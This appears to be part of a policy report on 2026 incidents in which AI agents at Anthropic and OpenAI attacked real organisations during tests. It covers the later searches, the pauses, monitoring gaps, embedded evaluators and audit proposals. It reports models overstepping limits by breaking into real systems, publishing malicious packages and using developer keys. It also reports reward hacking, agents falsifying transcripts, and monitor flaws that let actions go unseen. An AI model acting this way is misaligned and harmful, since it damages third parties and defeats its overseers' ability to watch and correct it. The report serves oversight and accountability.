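On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its records. It examined 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff stopped all cyber tests the day the search began and had found three intrusions into real organisations by 24 July. They notified those organisations on 27 July and published their findings on 30 July.

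All three incidents happened in tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, the test machines were connected to the internet, although Claude's instructions stated that they weren't. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and got into a database of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was online. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation, then stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

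Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models didn't have to break out of an isolated environment. But both companies had removed the safeguards that protect their public products, and neither was effectively watching the tests. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the machines were online. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so anyone watching would have had plenty of time to intervene. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally had software review only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Sampling works well for common problems but badly for rare, serious ones. The three intrusions involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic later searched. A random sample of 3,000 of those runs would have had only about a 12% chance of including any of the six.

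Even the full search missed an intrusion that Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, looked more closely at 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also had to revise its explanation, which is a reason to treat even careful early accounts of an incident with some caution. In July it had described the intrusions as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had seemed to believe that everything they encountered was simulated. After running experiments on the transcripts, Anthropic concluded in September that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and had acted recklessly. Mythos 5 kept taking harmful actions when researchers made it clearer that the systems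 were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been lucky, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

According to Axios, Meta said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that its models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Google has made a similar disclosure. Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access.

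### How long the people affected waited

Hugging Face caught its intruder within days, but others had to wait for a company to tell them. The incident at Australia's Medicare portal, which gives people access to public health insurance, took place on 18 June, and the government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. The earliest intrusion that Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April, so at least one victim was exposed for about three months before the company sent a warning. The January intrusion went undiscovered for even longer.

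A company may take a long time to report an incident because it kept quiet or because it didn't know about it. A legal deadline for reporting would help when a company keeps quiet, but it doesn't help the victim of an intrusion that nobody has noticed. In Anthropic's case, most of the delay came before discovery, and notification took three days once staff had identified the three intrusions.

*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. Those cases probably vary widely in severity. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. At the Department of Education they found and used developer keys, and in a case involving the Securities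 and Exchange Commission they reposted public information elsewhere. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the agents don't appear to have disclosed any non-public information.

### Who ordered the pauses and what ended them

Both companies stopped valuable work after these incidents. Neither has publicly identified the person or body that ordered any of the pauses.

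| Work paused | Ordered by | Length | What allowed it to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, from July | "We" | Varied by job | A check of each job against new security requirements |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, announced 18 August | "We" | Two weeks | Stronger isolation, attempts to break it, and wider monitoring |
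| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | "We" | Until 28 August | OpenAI had said it wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
| OpenAI: training and internal running of its frontier models, September | "We" | 11 days, ending 1 October | Break-out tests by AI agents, followed by repairs |
| Anthropic: cyber tests, from 23 July | "We" | Internal tests briefly; outside tests for less than six weeks | A filter that blocks escape attempts, stronger isolation, and new rules for partners |
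| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | "We" | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | A similar filter, and manual review of the remaining cases |

OpenAI's largest run shows how little outsiders can learn about a decision to resume. On 26 August, OpenAI wrote that the run remained on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, and two days later it restarted the run. OpenAI may have had nearly all of that evidence when it published the post, but readers couldn't have known that a restart was so close.

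The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. By then OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its defences. Press reports on 26 September described the halt as a new decision, but The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that training resumed 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start around 20 September. OpenAI may have stopped some work first and extended the pause later. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during this period.

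OpenAI used the time to have AI agents attack its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, so the July and August repairs had left serious gaps. OpenAI fixed the flaws and reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is encouraging, but a persistent group of agents might find a harder route.

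OpenAI announced the restart in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. The company had promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and its public statements do not show that anyone outside the company confirmed it had met this condition. Any pause was better than none, but OpenAI chose when it began, set the condition for ending it and judged whether it had met that condition.

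#### Changes to monitoring and staffing

OpenAI widened its monitoring and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Its new monitoring system relies on people to pause a run after an alert, although the company is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases. Anthropic automated more of the decision with a new filter that blocks a suspected escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task, and alerts a person. Automation avoids relying on the kind of judgement that went wrong at OpenAI on 27 June, but it will also interrupt some legitimate tests.

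Anthropic's largest transfer of staff came before it knew about any of the intrusions. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, as part of an effort that began in April. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. Anthropic acknowledged in the same post that the effort had missed evaluations, especially third-party evaluations, so even this much security work left out the area where the next incident happened.

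### What each source contributed

In the table below, "not known" means that none of the accounts cited above settles the point.

| Incident | Stewardship body | Written commitment | Operational controls | Disclosed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 18 June | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known; government told on 10 September |
| Hugging Face, July | Oversaw the later review; earlier role not known | Did not prevent it; role in stopping it not known | Did not prevent it; an alert on 19 July led to detection, and staff stopped the tests | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
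| Anthropic's four intrusions, from January | Not known | Not known | Did not prevent them; one model stopped by itself; later searches detected them | Anthropic, in July and September |
| Mythos 5 in the AI Security Institute's test | Not known | Not known | Not known | The institute, on 4 August |
| US government websites, summer | Not known | Not known | Not known | OpenAI, on 25 September |
| OpenAI research model online, September | Not known | Not known | Did not prevent it; OpenAI contained it, but how it detected it is not known | OpenAI |

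The boards and trusts may have done more than the table shows. Directors could have insisted in a private meeting on a pause, and the company would still have written that "we" paused. But there is no public example from these incidents of a board or trust preventing, detecting or stopping anything.

Written commitments have a somewhat better record if we include what happened afterwards. The Critical threshold helped bring about the restrictions OpenAI placed on its internal work with Astra in August. No threshold helped bring about restrictions on the research model that drove the July attack.

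### Engineering, management or governance

Engineers have good reason to think better controls would prevent such incidents, and the companies already had much of the necessary technology. OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the instructions and software surrounding its public ChatGPT product could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on its Fable 5 model would have blocked the three intrusions it disclosed in July.

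Training is also part of this explanation. OpenAI concluded that the attack was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. In at least one case during training, an agent received a high reward for breaking into a program to copy the answer. Anthropic tested the effect of such rewards by training a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. The resulting model tended to break out of simulated sandboxes and attack simulated companies, and it behaved worse than it had before this training.

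Engineers can work on these faults, but the fixes have limits. Anthropic found that its newer after-the-fact monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because they relied on the model's reasoning, which wrongly described the environment as simulated. That error would have contributed to both the misbehaviour and the monitors' failure to flag it. Anthropic's live filters reliably caught this behaviour, which is a reason for companies to use more than one kind of monitor.

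The management explanation accounts for more of the evidence. Both companies had concentrated their controls on public products and employees' everyday use of agents, and left gaps in the controls on their tests because they trusted the tests to be isolated. OpenAI had monitors but hadn't extended them to these tests, and its staff didn't connect three warnings. Anthropic had a working procedure for finding faulty training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. More accurate software wouldn't have corrected those decisions, because someone still had to pay for wider coverage, take warnings seriously and accept delays.

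Critics of private governance can reply that managers made these choices because nobody outside the company could require better ones. The evidence partly supports them. OpenAI could restart its tests two days after discovering that someone had taken control of an internal service, without publicly naming who approved the restart. Outsiders learned what happened mostly because the companies chose to publish it. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, a month after the disclosure, and that other states had asked the company to preserve documents.

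OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up weeks of valuable work without a regulator ordering them to, and published embarrassing details that helped other developers, so the incidents don't prove that private governance must fail. A regulator might well have missed the message board in May. But it could have required live monitoring of tests and a named person to approve restarts. Either requirement would have made the July attack less likely, although neither would have guaranteed a different decision on 27 June.

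### The incidents nobody hears about

The public record is a biased sample of what happens inside these companies. If a filter blocks an agent's first attempt to reach the internet, there is usually no victim to notify and no reason to publish a report. If an agent succeeds and nobody notices, the public doesn't hear about it either. Known incidents are those that controls failed to prevent, somebody later detected, and somebody decided to disclose.

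This makes it dangerous to rank companies by how many incidents they report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents at two companies each attempt 1,000 intrusions in a year. The careful company blocks 99% of them, finds eight of the ten that succeed and reports all eight. The careless company blocks 90%, finds five of the 100 that succeed and reports those. The careless company looks safer because it reports fewer incidents, even though it has ten times as many successful intrusions.

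Anthropic's search shows how much the number of known incidents depends on whether companies look for them. Anthropic had disclosed none of the four intrusions before OpenAI's announcement prompted it to check, and it found the fourth only because it was preparing material for an outside investigation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that duties to report an incident begin only once a company knows about it, and that finding out can be very expensive. A reporting law that doesn't also require companies to search could give them a reason to look less carefully.

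The bias makes it hard to judge how common these incidents are. In August, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days didn't establish an industry pattern. Later disclosures make a wider problem much more likely, but they don't establish a rate, because most companies haven't published how many runs they searched. Anthropic's figure of six affected runs out of 141,006 is more informative than a bare count of three intrusions, even though its search missed a case. If developers also published how many escape attempts their controls had blocked, outsiders could begin to tell a company with good controls from one that hasn't looked for incidents.

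## What outside reviewers can see, say and stop

All three sources of assurance share a weakness, because outsiders have to rely on the developer's own account. They can't check for themselves what a board asked in private, how close a company came to a threshold, or which jobs a monitor missed. Even if a developer published its count of blocked escape attempts, outsiders would be relying on the developer to count correctly.

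Companies can't solve this by publishing everything, because some of the details would help thieves, attackers or rivals. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many facts relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent experts to examine those facts in private and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as financial auditors do with company accounts.

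Five questions help to show how independent such a reviewer is.

1. Who pays? A reviewer who earns fees from the developer may lose the next contract over a harsh report.
2. Who sets the scope? A developer that chooses the dates, documents and interviewees can steer a reviewer away from the worst evidence without telling a single lie.
3. Who can redact? Readers can't weigh a conclusion if the developer has removed the evidence for it.
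4. Who receives the full report? If it goes only to management, the directors depend on management's summary.
5. What happens when the two sides disagree? The reviewer may have to give way, may be free to complain in public, or may be able to stop the work.

### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises in July and August 2026 to find out why its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In their report, Wijk and colleagues say they took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000.

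OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The investigators could always describe the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the private report contained more than 100. The public version opens with a statement that OpenAI made no other cuts important to the conclusions.

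Critics thought this fell well short of an independent investigation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI at first allowed the investigators only two days on site, and that they handed much of their analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than human researchers. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but both facts come from the investigators' own report.

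The limits on scope weakened the inquiry more than the shortage of time did. It left out the subjects on which OpenAI's managers had most to lose: the message boards that agents had used in May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards, and how the company had handled its investigation.

The investigators acknowledged other limits. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack, and they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask the company for data. For the first four days they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300.

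To check whether this set was complete, they then picked 100 random messages from the agents' board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that they had the transcripts of agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. OpenAI had supplied both sets of records, so the check could not rule out every omission, but the company would have found it hard to hide a large group of agents.

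No human could have read all this material. If the average transcript ran to 3 million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 195,000 hours to read all 1,300, nearly a century of full-time work. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although it had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. A reviewer who has to use the developer's own model to read the evidence depends on the developer in a way that the usual questions about fees and contracts would not reveal.

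METR works without a fee, but it still depends on companies to invite it back. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they worried about discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this worry affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Their findings about the agents deserve trust because they published their methods and OpenAI gave them a great deal of raw material. But they were not free to decide what needed investigating, and METR can return only if invited, which is much weaker than having a right to return.

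### What came of the promise to embed evaluators

On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months and can follow a lead into internal documents, whereas a conventional outside tester usually receives a finished model and has to test it by a deadline.

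OpenAI had already tried a small version. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. This is good evidence that deep access is worth having, since two people found the flaw in only three weeks.

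The public learned much less than OpenAI did. The company received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

#### METR at Anthropic

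Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Other METR researchers who work with Anthropic can't see the embedded team's work.

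METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that it set in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. These terms are better than those for METR's November report on AI-driven acceleration, from which Anthropic could cut anything that wasn't already public.

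They also seem to have required some negotiation. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, says both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

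Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that big banks get teams of resident examiners, and that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the reading. A larger difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change, and the bank can't ask the examiner to leave.

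#### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and intends to test the monitors again. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December on OpenAI's alignment tests.

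The fourth, Goodfire, studies what happens inside models and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

This falls short of what Altman promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each Transluce researcher and decides on every request to see more, though Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

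Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees at all, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

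Employees who remember that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact, may not speak freely once the company has to join the conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the main driver of the July attack was one of these models. Transluce's full findings will still go to the Safety and Security Committee, so directors will see the unpublished results.

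| | METR and Redwood inquiry, August | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | None, but free use of models | Anthropic's criteria rule out shares or financial dependence | None; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Scope | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed the questions | Most of what the company's risk teams can see | Selected tests and models; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
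| Redaction | Anything not already public | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| Full report | OpenAI | Not stated | Safety and Security Committee |
| Disagreement | A public statement about important cuts | Public objection | Appeal to executives and the committee; public statement |

#### Whether evaluators can halt anything

Transluce's published terms give it no power to halt training, internal use or release, and press accounts of METR's position at Anthropic describe only a right to publish. Transluce comes closest to having the power to halt a release, because it can take a concern directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which has that power. METR's main leverage at Anthropic is that executives know it can publish without asking them.

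While developers still choose their own evaluators, giving evaluators a veto would give developers more reason to pick lenient ones. A better arrangement would let evaluators trigger a short pause and leave the final decision to a body that has seen their evidence.

### How much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

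| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best practice of January 2026, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
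| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions again | A fuller range of systems, processes and risks, but not the absence of serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose a company that is trying to mislead the auditor | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Transluce's pilot looks closest to AAL-1, since it covers selected tests and OpenAI controls any further access. METR's position at Anthropic is closer to AAL-2. Neither arrangement could rule out deception by a determined company. The July agents also experimented with falsifying their own transcripts, which suggests that auditors will have to guard against deception by the models too.

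An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings, like safety cases, to expire when their stated conditions no longer hold. They propose periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after a major release or incident, and automated checks on whatever changes fastest.

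To protect independence, the paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and that people observe waiting periods when they move between auditing and industry. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a careless auditor's accreditation. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American listed companies. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who would gain work if developers adopted the plan, but the safeguards would constrain their organisations too.

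### Auditors who report to the board

Most listed companies and banks also employ internal auditors, who check controls and report directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what this would involve at an AI developer. A Chief Audit Executive would propose an audit plan based on the company's main risks, the board would approve it, and the auditors would have access to internal information without needing an invitation.

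The auditors could work on three levels. Model audits examine dangerous abilities and the reliability of filters, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date fastest. Audits of the surrounding systems check whether logging, access limits and incident response work in practice. Governance audits examine who can approve or block a release and whether warnings reach those people. They are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but good paperwork can hide technical failure. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents but left known flaws unrepaired.

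Gomez and colleagues compare staffing an audit team in-house, outsourcing it fully and combining the two. Employees know the company well and can handle its secrets safely, but outsiders may accuse them of judging their own work. An outside firm looks more independent, but the company has to share confidential data with it, and the firm may also want to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour keeping an internal Chief Audit Executive who brings in specialists for particular audits. Engineers who move into the audit team would have to wait before auditing controls they had helped to build.

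Other industries usually audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit would miss two or three releases between visits. They suggest keeping yearly audits for governance and stable systems, adding reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens, and automating some checks to run continuously.

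Internal auditors are not financially independent, because the developer employs them. They can also be no more independent than the board they report to, and Altman and Amodei have each sat on the board that oversees their own work. Their advantage is that they are already inside the company when a problem begins. An auditor who had followed up the May sightings of the message board might have recognised what the June alert meant.

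### Auditing a board, a policy and a monitor

An auditor could test a stewardship body by tracing serious alarms up to the directors. Suppose a company's monitors raised 40 such alarms in a quarter. The auditor would take the list from the monitoring logs, not from management's summary, and look for each alarm in the papers sent to the directors. If only 12 appeared, the auditor would ask who had left out the other 28 and why. The auditor would then check the minutes for how long the directors took to respond and whether any decision changed. Because real stops are rare, the auditor could also ask the committee, without warning, to halt a minor training run, and time how long the computers took to stop.

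Auditors need to check a written policy differently, by taking one promise and looking for evidence that the company broke it. To check Anthropic's promise not to weaken its protections against biological misuse, an auditor could run the same secret set of attacks against this year's filters and next year's, and compare the results. To check a promise to stop, in Astra's case, the auditor would establish when test results first suggested the Critical level, when OpenAI finished specifying the safeguards its framework required, and what training took place in between.

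An auditor checking a monitor should start with coverage, the share of jobs that the monitor watches. The team that runs it can list every job the monitor watches but may not know about the jobs it misses, so the auditor needs a second list from another source, such as the records used to bill departments for computing. If billing shows 50,000 jobs and the monitor's log contains 47,500 of them, coverage is 95% and the auditor has 2,500 jobs to investigate. A comparison like this might have found the version of OpenAI's research model that was still running on 29 July, six days after staff had reported the shutdown complete.

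The auditor would next plant harmless violations in jobs that the monitor does cover. If the monitor missed 15 of 300, its failure rate for violations of that type would be about 5%. The auditor could also let some of the alarms proceed without intervening, to see whether the people on call stopped the work. This step tests the board's delegation of authority, the written rule and the software together, and it would have been the most useful one to try at OpenAI before 27 June.

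### What governments require and companies have promised

No developer has to submit to an audit this thorough. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its terms call for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, which is close to what the audit proposals recommend, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

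OpenAI has already described its November pilots as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz found it plausible that the pilots meet those commitments, but noted that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. If the pilots do meet the commitments, a company can satisfy the accord with reviewers whose staff it approves and whose access it controls.

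State law will go further in one respect: Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. At a rate of one major release every 110 days, a developer could release three more models before then. California's contribution is a registry of auditors, which can help the public find out who does this work but doesn't by itself oblige a developer to hire auditors or act on their findings.

ITPro reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, calling the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial. A lawsuit gives the state powers that no embedded evaluator has. The state can question executives under oath, and a judge can order the company to hand over documents it would rather keep private and, if the state wins, to stop the conduct at issue. Lawsuits usually take years,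 so they are better at establishing what went wrong than at stopping a training run already under way.
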